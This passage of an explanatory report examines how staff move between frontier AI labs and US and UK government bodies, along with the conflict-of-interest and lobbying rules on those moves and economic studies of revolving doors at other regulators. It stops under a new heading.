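Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. He is an engineer and former dean at Purdue University who had taken over NIST only three weeks earlier, on 30 June. Commerce expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that there still wasn't one, and no appointment seems to have followed by early December. The three CAISI officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, the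 president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their names aren't public, so it isn't clear whether any of them came from a lab.

By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support, the Associated Press reports. A lab might want this because it takes safety testing seriously, because a federal tester could prevent stricter state laws, or because the institute's approval is good for business. A lab could have any of these motives even if the institute employed none of its former staff.

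### The president's advisers

The people who have shaped AI policy in Trump's second White House came mostly from investment firms, law and government. The largest exception was Elon Musk, whose government job wasn't in AI. He owned xAI, a frontier lab, throughout the months in 2025 when he led the administration's cost-cutting drive, and he had helped found OpenAI a decade earlier. He could talk to the president whenever he liked, but unlike a researcher who has left a lab, he still had a company to promote.

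David Sacks, the first AI czar, is a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI companies, and before that managed products at large technology firms. Michael Kratsios had the closest ties to the labs. After serving as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, he became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for the labs. Having labs as customers could make a person sympathetic to them, but Scale AI did not build frontier models itself.

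An investor's interests can also conflict with a lab's. In July 2026 Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed a push to restrict Chinese AI models. He argued that it mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to get rid of open-source competition. In September he backed the idea of a slowdown and the warnings about AI from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But he told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

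Sacks gave up the czar's job in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Krishnan was preparing to leave in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how influence then spread to a wider group. Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took Amazon's call raising concerns about Anthropic's safety, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen contact with the company after Bessent told her how Mythos might affect banks. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks and Krishnan's work, including their push for federal law to override state AI laws.

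None of these officials is known for working at a lab. Amazon, a large company and one of Anthropic's main investors, got in touch with a cabinet member as a company to raise a complaint that mattered to national policy.

Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI in October, is a lawyer. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was the US attorney for the Southern District of New York before he became director of national intelligence. He told CNBC in September that super intelligence was a national security issue, and he rejected calls for a pause on the grounds that other countries would carry on. KUNR lists the other members of his Super Intelligence Force:

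- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office and formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz

Two members of Trump's AI team have therefore come from a single investment firm, and none have come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In early December the force met representatives of the AI companies to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed in September, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They attended the meeting as signatories and did not need a former colleague on the government side to take part.

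The Biden White House was friendlier to the people around Anthropic, but there too the connection didn't come through former lab staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns Jason Matheny, who had founded a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and was a senior technology adviser from March 2021 to June 2022. Using documents obtained under freedom of information law, the newspaper reports that he hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported, and that he and they had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people have called this a conflict of interest.

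The dates weaken the claim that the company was behind it. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and released its first public model in 2023, so for most of Matheny's time at the White House it was a small start-up without a product. The donor, the officials and the company may simply have shared the same beliefs about AI. If so, the ideas reached government through a funder and a set of think tanks, and would probably have done so even if Anthropic had never existed.

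### Officials who went to the labs

Elizabeth Kelly is the only head of the US institute known to have joined a lab. She left the government in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and went to Anthropic, where she leads work on applying its models in areas such as health and education. In August 2024, while she was head, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

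That sequence is consistent with the first route of influence, hope of a later job, but little else supports that explanation. Both labs signed, Kelly's institute relied on their consent and so had its own reasons to stay on good terms, and she left when a new administration with different priorities came in. The case would be stronger with evidence that Anthropic got better treatment than OpenAI, or that she was already thinking about the job.

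Tarun Chhabra went from the National Security Council, where he coordinated policy on technology and national security, to Anthropic, where he has led national security policy. Officials at the council worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic has publicly supported. A company that hires a former official like him gains knowledge of how the rules came about, but it may also have chosen him because he already agreed with it.

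Dean Ball's move to OpenAI drew more attention. He had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that he would join on 6 July to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. He reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

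The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) connected OpenAI's hiring of Ball to its plan to go public and to its smoother relations with Washington at a time when Anthropic was in trouble over export rules. The article noted that Ball often criticises both AI companies and government, and that OpenAI wanted him to "pressure-test" its thinking. He kept a position at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

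Ball no longer held a government post when OpenAI hired him. He had left the science office in August 2025, after about four months, and gone to the think tank. He joined the company nearly a year after writing the plan. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, describes him as advising the White House before he took the job, so he may have given informal advice in between.

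Two other officials reportedly left for frontier labs in 2026, though neither move is as well established as Ball's. Thomas Lind, who was head of policy and senior adviser to Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly went to OpenAI, and Sihao Huang reportedly went to Anthropic. Axios reported in June that Lind planned to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. CNBC wrote about the pattern of such moves in October.

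In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army in August after disagreements with Hegseth. As senior adviser for national security and modernisation, he advises public and private partners and helps OpenAI promote what it calls "democratic AI", according to Kommersant's *OpenAI наняла экс-министра армии США Дэна Дрисколла*, which relays Bloomberg. Driscoll is clearly valuable to the company for his knowledge of the military, but because he had fallen out with Hegseth, his hiring is imperfect evidence of whether OpenAI gained access to the military's current leadership.

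Hiring former officials can also hurt a lab. Anthropic hired several people from the Biden administration in early 2025, which annoyed the Trump officials who worked on AI, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. That June, the company nearly gave its top government relations job to a Republican, then called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. A year later, Anthropic was paying a lobbying firm with links to Trump.

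### What the Revolving Door Project counted

The largest attempt to count these moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that wants future Democratic administrations to keep industry figures out of senior posts. Its tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), first appeared on 3 August and listed 98 senior Biden officials who had gone on to the AI industry. A week later the group put the figure at over 100.

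The researchers searched for former executive branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. This is a sensible way to find people who moved, but it can't show how common such moves are because it leaves out everyone who went to a university, a law firm or a bank. An American president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so a hundred people would be a small share of the total, though a larger share of the senior posts.

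The bigger problem is how the project defines an AI company. It set out to include only firms that depend heavily on AI, but its categories cover chip makers, defence contractors, start-ups, trade associations, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI. A move from the State Department to one of these consultancies therefore counts the same as a move to OpenAI. Between the two versions, the project also added other investment firms to its venture capital category, which may explain some of the increase in a week.

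A breakdown by employer helps. In Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published on 12 August, the counts for four companies are:

| Company | Former Biden officials |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 |
| Anthropic | 14 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Palantir | 3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 people, roughly a third of the list. The newsletter gives no figure for Google, so the share for all frontier labs is probably somewhat higher. Palantir sells data software to the government and doesn't train frontier models. About half or more of the people on the list went to companies that never come up in debates about pausing frontier AI.

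Katrina Mulligan, a former senior defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work for federal civilian agencies. Two of OpenAI's recruits, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came from the Commerce Department's programme of subsidies for chip factories. These people know how agencies buy things, award money and think about security, and their work overlaps only slightly with safety testing.

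The project argues that the companies are preparing for the next Democratic administration, and that officials reveal something when they choose to help AI firms gain political power. It concedes that the Trump administration's cuts pushed some people out of government who had meant to stay. This matters for the first route, because an official who lost a job without warning had less opportunity to trade favours for the next one. The tracker covers only Biden's officials, so it leaves out Ball, Driscoll and anyone else from Trump's administration.

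### Comparing the two directions

The best-documented moves at the top, in both directions, come to a short list.

| Person | Government role | Lab | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US institute | OpenAI, until 2021 | Into government, April 2024 |
| Collin Burns | CAISI director, for a few days or not at all | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Into government, April 2026 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US institute | Anthropic | To a lab, 2025 |
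| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic | To a lab, 2025 |
| Dean Ball | White House science office | OpenAI | To a lab, July 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI | To a lab, November 2026 |

The counts of two people going into government and 36 leaving it for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show that movement is almost entirely one way, because they cover different groups. The 36 came from across the executive branch, including people who dealt with chips, special operations and homeland security, while the two held or nearly held posts at one small institute. Among the institute's leaders, two came from labs and one left for a lab. Including junior technical staff could change the picture, but nobody seems to have published a count of them.

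The people moving in each direction also bring different expertise. Christiano and Burns were researchers who knew how to test or supervise a model, and any influence they brought from the labs would have shown up in what the institute tested and how. Kelly, Chhabra, Ball and Driscoll brought the labs knowledge of how government works and contacts there. Moves to the labs strengthen the companies directly, because a company can tell a former official what to ask the government for, while a former lab researcher in government takes orders from someone else.

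Pay and politics both favour moves from government to the labs. An official who joins a lab usually earns far more, and a change of president empties thousands of posts at once, as it did in January 2025. A researcher who leaves a lab for government takes a large pay cut and, since Burns, has to consider whether a former employer's argument with the Pentagon could end the job in its first week. Britain has changed prime minister more than once since 2024, but Irving and Leung kept their posts through the first change and left for personal reasons.

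The Revolving Door Project reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and another $1.54 million on outside firms, including the Trump-linked Ballard Partners. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and $660,000, respectively. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in a half-year when the Pentagon had blacklisted it and the Commerce Department had restricted its models. The lobbying may not have worked very well, or Anthropic might have fared worse without it.

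Senior Democrats who now work at OpenAI or Anthropic are natural candidates to return to government under a future Democratic president. They would have recently earned a salary from a lab, might own shares in it, and would know far more about the labs than most officials do. The Revolving Door Project wants to keep them out of high-level posts, especially those that deal with AI policy or government purchasing. If it succeeds, a Democratic administration would exclude people for having worked at a lab, much as Trump's appears to have excluded Burns.

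## What rules limit the influence of people who change sides?

In the US, the strictest rules for people who move between labs and government are criminal laws. Britain relies mainly on terms of appointment and on advice that it expects former officials to follow. Both countries' rules focus on ways a private interest could change a government decision, such as through shares in a company, a job offer from it or a request on its behalf. They don't restrict the ideas and friendships people take with them.

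### Shares and job offers in the US

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also treats certain other interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and any company with which the official is negotiating a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law wilfully.

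Suppose a CAISI researcher still owns shares in Anthropic and a manager asks them to test the company's next model. The law applies only to a "particular matter", one focused on specific people or companies or an identifiable class of them. A test of one company's model clearly qualifies. A standard for the handful of frontier labs probably would too, but a strategy for the whole economy probably wouldn't. For the law to apply, the test must also have a direct and predictable effect on the value of the shares, which is harder to judge. Investors might ignore a routine result, while a finding that delayed the model's release could cost the company a lot.

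If the law applies, the researcher can stay out of the matter, sell the shares or ask for a waiver, which the agency can grant if it considers the holding too small to affect their judgment. Holdings of up to $15,000 in a company involved in the matter are exempt, but only if the shares trade publicly, so shares in a private lab don't qualify. Private shares are also harder to sell, because employees can often sell only when the company arranges it. A full-time official who has to sell can get a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax.

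The job-offer rule partly addresses the worry that officials will favour a company because they hope to work there later. Ethics regulations extend the rule to earlier steps, such as sending a company a CV. But an official who hopes for an offer and has not contacted anyone has nothing to declare.

### Recent employers in the US

Former lab employees who have sold all their shares still have ties to a recent employer, which a separate regulation on impartiality covers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should not work on a matter in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The period is two years if the company gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning they might join the government.

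This regulation covers only matters that involve specific parties. A researcher who left OpenAI last month needs permission to test an OpenAI model, but from their first day in government they can help write a standard that applies to every developer. Habits of thought from a lab would probably affect the standard more than the test.

The agency can also let the researcher run the test if the government's need for them outweighs doubts about their impartiality. One factor is how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. That may be very hard in a small technical institute, so the exception is easiest to justify where the institute depends most on lab alumni.

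Christiano left OpenAI about three years before he joined the US institute, so this regulation no longer covered his old job. Burns came almost straight from Anthropic. The usual remedy would have been to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic for up to a year, which would have been awkward for the director of an institute that tests the company's models. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House chose to remove him instead.

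### Lobbying after leaving the US government

Section 207 of the same title restricts former officials who contact the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it. The length of the ban depends on their rank and on what they worked on:

- **Permanent:** matters involving specific parties in which they took part personally and substantially.
- **Two years:** similar matters that were under their responsibility during their last year in office.
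- **One year:** any matter they raise with their old agency, if they were senior officials. Cabinet secretaries face a stricter two-year version.

Elizabeth Kelly led the US institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, so she probably can never represent the company to the government about that agreement. She can speak for it on other subjects once any shorter ban ends. Section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 bars the most senior former Defense Department officials from lobbying the department for two years. Dan Driscoll resigned as Army secretary in August 2026, so he can't lobby the department for OpenAI until August 2028. Dean Ball started at OpenAI almost a year after leaving the White House science office, so the one-year ban, if he was senior enough for it to apply, had only weeks left.

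Kelly and Ball can advise their employers behind the scenes. Ball, for example, can tell a colleague whom to call at the science office and what to ask for, as long as he doesn't make the call himself. Driscoll has less freedom with the Defense Department, because his two-year ban also covers preparing, planning and coordinating other people's lobbying. Section 207 also exempts communications that only provide scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. A former CAISI researcher at a lab could therefore explain the lab's test results to old colleagues.

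### Part-time advisers in the US

Many of the president's advisers are special government employees, a category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, with or without pay. They can keep their outside jobs. Section 208 still applies to them, but the one-year lobbying ban doesn't apply if they worked fewer than 60 days in their last year in government.

David Sacks and Elon Musk were both special government employees in 2025. The White House gave Sacks waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while he still held some related investments. Musk owned a frontier lab, so section 208 should have kept him out of any particular matter that would predictably affect its value. But only the Justice Department can bring a case, and it is unlikely to prosecute an adviser the president wants to keep.

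### Britain's Business Appointment Rules

British officials who leave for outside jobs fall under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. Its stated aims include preventing reasonable concern that hope of a future job influenced an official's work, or that a company gained an improper advantage by hiring the official. The strictness of the process depends on the official's rank.

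| Rank | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | All | The prime minister, on independent advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Those that meet one of the listed conditions | The official's department |
| Everyone below | Normally one year | Those that meet one of the listed conditions | The official's department |

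Permanent secretaries, who run departments, must normally wait at least three months before starting an outside job. They and directors general usually face a two-year ban on lobbying the government for their new employer. Departments can impose conditions or a waiting period on more junior staff, and can pay them while they wait.

Until October 2025 the independent advice came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains in *Jobs after government* that ACOBA's advice had no basis in law and that the committee could do little about a breach except report it to ministers. The committee's former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "toothless".

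The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that advice on senior officials had passed to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, and advice on former ministers to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards. He also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules would now have to repay their severance pay. The Institute for Government points out that nobody can force them to without new legislation. It adds that the closure left the rules unchanged, although the government asked the commission to review those for officials.

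The ban on lobbying still allows some contact with government. The Civil Service Commission's *Advice under the Business Appointment Rules* (2025) defines lobbying as communication meant to influence a decision, policy or contract, and allows social contact that is unrelated to it. The Cabinet Office's guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* also lets former officials provide factual information and accept the government's invitations to meetings, but they may not request meetings themselves. The restriction on requesting meetings matters less at a frontier lab than at most companies, because governments invite the labs anyway.

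### The letters on Sunak and Booth-Smith

In 2025 the UK's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) approved Anthropic's hiring of former prime minister Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith, who had been his chief of staff in Downing Street. Booth-Smith took a full-time job in external affairs in May. Sunak became a part-time senior adviser in October and said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

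ACOBA considered whether each man's job with Anthropic could be a reward for past favours in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith and its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak. It thought not, because neither man had made a decision specific to Anthropic. Sunak had met the company once, at a round table in May 2023, which Booth-Smith had watched without speaking.

That approach works better for a minister who awards a contract than for one who shapes policy for a whole industry. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit, and the committee accepted that people could see his policies as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic. It treated this as a reason to restrict the role, but did not find that he had done anything wrong.

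The committee attached five conditions to Sunak's job and six to Booth-Smith's.

| Subject | Sunak | Booth-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged government information | Never to use it | Never to use it |
| Lobbying the UK government or using contacts there for Anthropic | Banned for two years | Banned for two years |
| Advice on UK government bids and contracts | Banned for two years | Banned for two years |
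| Advice connected with his old job | For two years, only strategy, economics and geopolitics that don't conflict with his time in office | For two years, none on policies he worked on or to clients he dealt with in office |
| Contact with the UK government for Anthropic | May not start any for two years | None for two years, unless the government contacts him |
| Lobbying contacts elsewhere to win business | No condition | Banned for two years for contacts made in office |

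The two-year conditions ran from each man's last day in government, so much of the period had passed before he started at Anthropic. ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) dates his departure to May 2024, so his conditions expired in May 2026, a year into the job. ACOBA notes that Sunak left office in July 2024, so his expired in July 2026, about nine months after the letter. The ban on using privileged information remains, and Parliament's codes separately bar both men from lobbying for pay.

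The rules appear to have worked as far as they could for the first year. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep both men away from lobbying and hired someone else to deal with the British government. But Booth-Smith's duties included helping the company develop its policy positions, so he could use his experience to help decide what Anthropic should seek from governments, and a colleague could then ask for it. The guidance explicitly allows former officials to use the skills and experience they gained in government.

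### Institute researchers and unpaid advisers

The Business Appointment Rules cover permanent and fixed-term civil servants, as well as special advisers (political appointees). UK AISI is part of a government department and its technical staff have government pensions, so most of them are presumably civil servants. If so, the rules would apply for one year after a researcher left, or two years for a senior civil servant.

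A researcher who wanted to join a lab would have to apply to their department first if they had had any official dealings with the lab in the previous two years, such as testing its models, or if they had seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Much of the institute's work involves unreleased models from competing companies, so few of its evaluators could join a frontier lab without applying. The guidance warns that placing conditions on a move can't always deal with exposure to such information, and in those cases the department can advise against the move.

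It also treats a return to a former profession as a reason for less concern. This would benefit someone like Tomek Korbak, who went from Anthropic to the institute and then to OpenAI. Outsiders can't check how his department handled the move to OpenAI, because departments publish summaries only for the senior civil service.

The rules are less clear about people on loan to the institute. They mention civil servants seconded to other organisations, but not people seconded from a company, who may remain that company's employees.

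Unpaid advisers appointed directly by ministers seem to fall outside the rules. The best-documented case is Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was Keir Starmer's AI adviser before Jade Leung. A minister confirmed in reply to Clark (2025), *Matt Clifford*, that Clifford was appointed directly and without pay. Leung also had a job at the institute while she was adviser, so the rules probably did cover her.

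The limits on Clifford came from his terms of appointment, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. He held shares in about 40 companies directly and in others through funds. Under the terms, he couldn't buy more AI-related holdings, take part in decisions to invest in or sell them, or change the size of a stake without permission. He also had to stay out of public procurement decisions and any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest.

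The only holding he had to try to sell was his stake in the British AI company Faculty. He could charge no more than its price when he signed the agreement, so that he wouldn't profit from any rise while he was in government. DSIT recorded the sale as complete by February 2025. Britain therefore let an adviser keep most of his AI investments under a freeze, whereas Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his Anthropic stake.

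Clifford's published terms didn't ban him from lobbying or joining an AI company after he left. The longest restriction lasted ten weeks and concerned his investment firm. He stepped down as adviser in 2025 and joined Anthropic in September 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. A senior civil servant making the same move would still have been within the two-year period.

### Christiano and Clifford in September 2026

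That job led to a public argument because Clifford still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, including AI. In the same month, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while he was still a senior adviser at CAISI. Both men offered to stay out of some decisions, but only Christiano's arrangement seems to have survived.

The OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". It described him as a current CAISI adviser, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his role in the past tense. He also joined the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, and would be a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board.

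Section 208 required him to stay out of OpenAI matters because the foundation owns a large stake in the company, and the law treats an organisation's financial interests as its directors' own. The same rule may also explain the wider recusal, since a bad test result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI, but the foundation didn't give its reasons.

Clifford's arrangement was narrower. Before he announced his job at Anthropic on 2 September, the business ministry had agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Anthropic defended the appointment by saying that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

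Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign two days later. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) gives both the Guardian's report that MPs had forced him out and his own explanation that he didn't want his other job to distract from ARIA's work. He told a critic that nobody had asked him to resign. The criticism still seems the most likely cause, since he had planned to keep both jobs and changed his mind within days.

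Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. Leaving the room during discussions of Anthropic would not have solved that problem, because the useful information could come from a discussion of another company. Anthropic's defence dealt with who made the decisions, and the ministry's promise about information depended on Clifford's discretion.

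Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under stricter terms than before, while the government looked for a successor. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships in that period and that ARIA would report to the ministry every two weeks. He didn't say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to be enough. The Commons business committee also asked, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), whether the government would publish its original assessment. McDonald described the safeguards but didn't include the assessment.

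Recusal was easier for the adviser, who could give up a category of work, than for the chair, who was responsible for the whole organisation. Clifford's new job was to deal with governments on a company's behalf, while Christiano's was to oversee a company's safety, though he also owes duties to the foundation. But both could bring confidential information to their new jobs. Christiano may have seen other labs' unreleased models at CAISI, and although US law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, he can't forget what he learned when he advises OpenAI.

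### What the rules leave alone

Christiano's views show the limits of recusal. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He had held similar worries before he joined the government. If he tells CAISI colleagues to prioritize studying loss of control, he may change the institute's work without taking part in any OpenAI matter or evaluation.

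It would be hard to write a rule against this kind of influence without also barring experts. A ministry hires a researcher for their judgment about which tests are worth running, and that judgment came partly from a lab. Friendships are also hard to regulate. The British rules permit a former official to have dinner with old colleagues, and nobody can check whether they discussed policy. Darling proposes a legally binding cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies they designed policy around. This would delay lobbying and make inside information less useful, but it would do little about people moving from labs into government.

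Rules on owning shares and taking part in specific decisions are better suited to the risk of a company buying a favour. They can also be checked to some extent, because officials declare what they own and records show who signed a decision. But most junior staff's declarations aren't published, so they don't help much.

### What recusal costs a small institute

An AI evaluator who must avoid one frontier lab loses a large share of the work because there are so few labs, whereas a meat inspector whose brother works at one plant can still inspect hundreds of others. The evaluator may lose all of the work if testing one lab's model affects the value of its rivals, as Christiano's recusal seems to imply.

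CAISI gave up a lot in his case, because evaluating frontier models had been a main part of his work there and he is one of the best-known specialists in the field. He can still advise on standards and on research that doesn't involve a particular model. CAISI had a small budget and no permanent director, so it was badly placed to replace him. UK AISI is larger and could more easily reassign a test, but that wouldn't help if its chief scientist had the conflict, because the chief scientist influences how it tests every lab.

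Strict recusal also keeps former lab staff from the work where they are most useful. Someone who spent four years at OpenAI knows where its safeguards are likely to be weak, but would be barred from working on OpenAI's models. An institute could avoid recusals altogether only by hiring people who had never worked at a lab, and it would then depend more on the labs to explain their own systems.

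## What do studies of other industries show about staff who move between firms and government?

Economists have learned most about the revolving door from agencies where officials make thousands of similar decisions and leave a record of who made each one. In the US these include the patent office, the stock market regulator and the banking supervisors. Whether the moves do harm seems to vary by agency, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Some officials were lenient towards firms that later hired them, while others seem to have got good jobs by being tough.

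### Hope of a later job

The clearest evidence that the hope of a later job with a firm changes officials' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover sheet of the office's letters names both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other is. Supervisors must approve each decision but rarely look closely.

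*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within small specialist groups, so examiners couldn't choose easy applications from firms they liked. The study also compared how the same examiner treated different firms, which rules out the possibility that those who left were simply lenient with everyone.

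Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more likely to grant patents to other firms nearby. Someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann treated those as prospective employers. The average application had a 63% chance of success. The table shows how much that chance rose, with ranges that cover different statistical controls.

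| Firm that filed the application | Rise in the chance of a patent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5–11.9 |
| Another firm in the same ZIP code | 4.2–7.5 |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0–3.4 |

The lowest figure for the city could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be.

Several results suggest that examiners were thinking about future jobs when they granted these patents. They count against the more innocent explanation that an examiner admired a firm, granted its applications for good reasons and then went to work there. The extra leniency averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners also tended to take jobs near the universities where they had studied, and those who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their old university, while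 those who stayed did not.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents and were broader. Examiners usually make a firm narrow its main claim, which adds about 65 words, but their future employers had to add 11.5–13.9 fewer words.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think examiners could be lenient towards possible employers without striking a deal, because people avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a favour. They don't recommend limits on later jobs, since limits might put talented people off joining the patent office. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so these may have been good examiners except when a possible employer was involved. Credit rating analysts show a similar but smaller bias. In two studies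 that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, analysts gave companies they later worked for ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, and one of the studies found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American stock market, have a reason to prosecute aggressively, because it shows their skill to private law firms that hire people to defend companies against the SEC. But they could also go easy on a firm's clients to make friends there. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tests which incentive is stronger.

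*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* follows 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Those who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive while in government. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft of the paper, reported that they more often referred cases to the Justice Department or named chief executives as defendants. Overall, the evidence fits the idea that lawyers were showing off their skill, though deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of favour-seeking.

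This contradicts the patent study less than it seems to. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the SEC result isn't specific to particular defendants, so a lawyer could have been tough in general and still gone easier on the clients of one firm. An ambitious lawyer might also prosecute harder and get better offers without either causing the other. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) focuses on how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and strictness. Incentives are hard to measure because a lawyer who badly wanted a law firm job and never got one looks the same in the data as a lawyer who never hoped for one.

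The evidence on bank regulators is more indirect. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to study when people moved between regulators and other employers. The dataset covers more than 35,000 current and former regulators (quoted in Cochrane, 2014), and Cochrane notes that about 10% of the sample moved in one direction or the other each year.

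Lucca and colleagues compared American states and found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, though even more people joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was lax. The researchers concluded that banks were paying for what people had learned at the regulator, which they call "regulatory schooling". On this theory, a regulator who wants a bank job has a reason to make the rules strict or complicated, because that makes expertise in them more valuable.

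But figures on how many people moved in a state don't show how any of them treated the bank that hired them. The patent study tracked how individuals treated the firms that hired them, so it is better evidence about favouritism. Lucca and colleagues' research is more useful on recruitment. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in banking regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest, and the economists warned that restricting moves could make it even harder to attract them.

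### What companies gain when they hire officials

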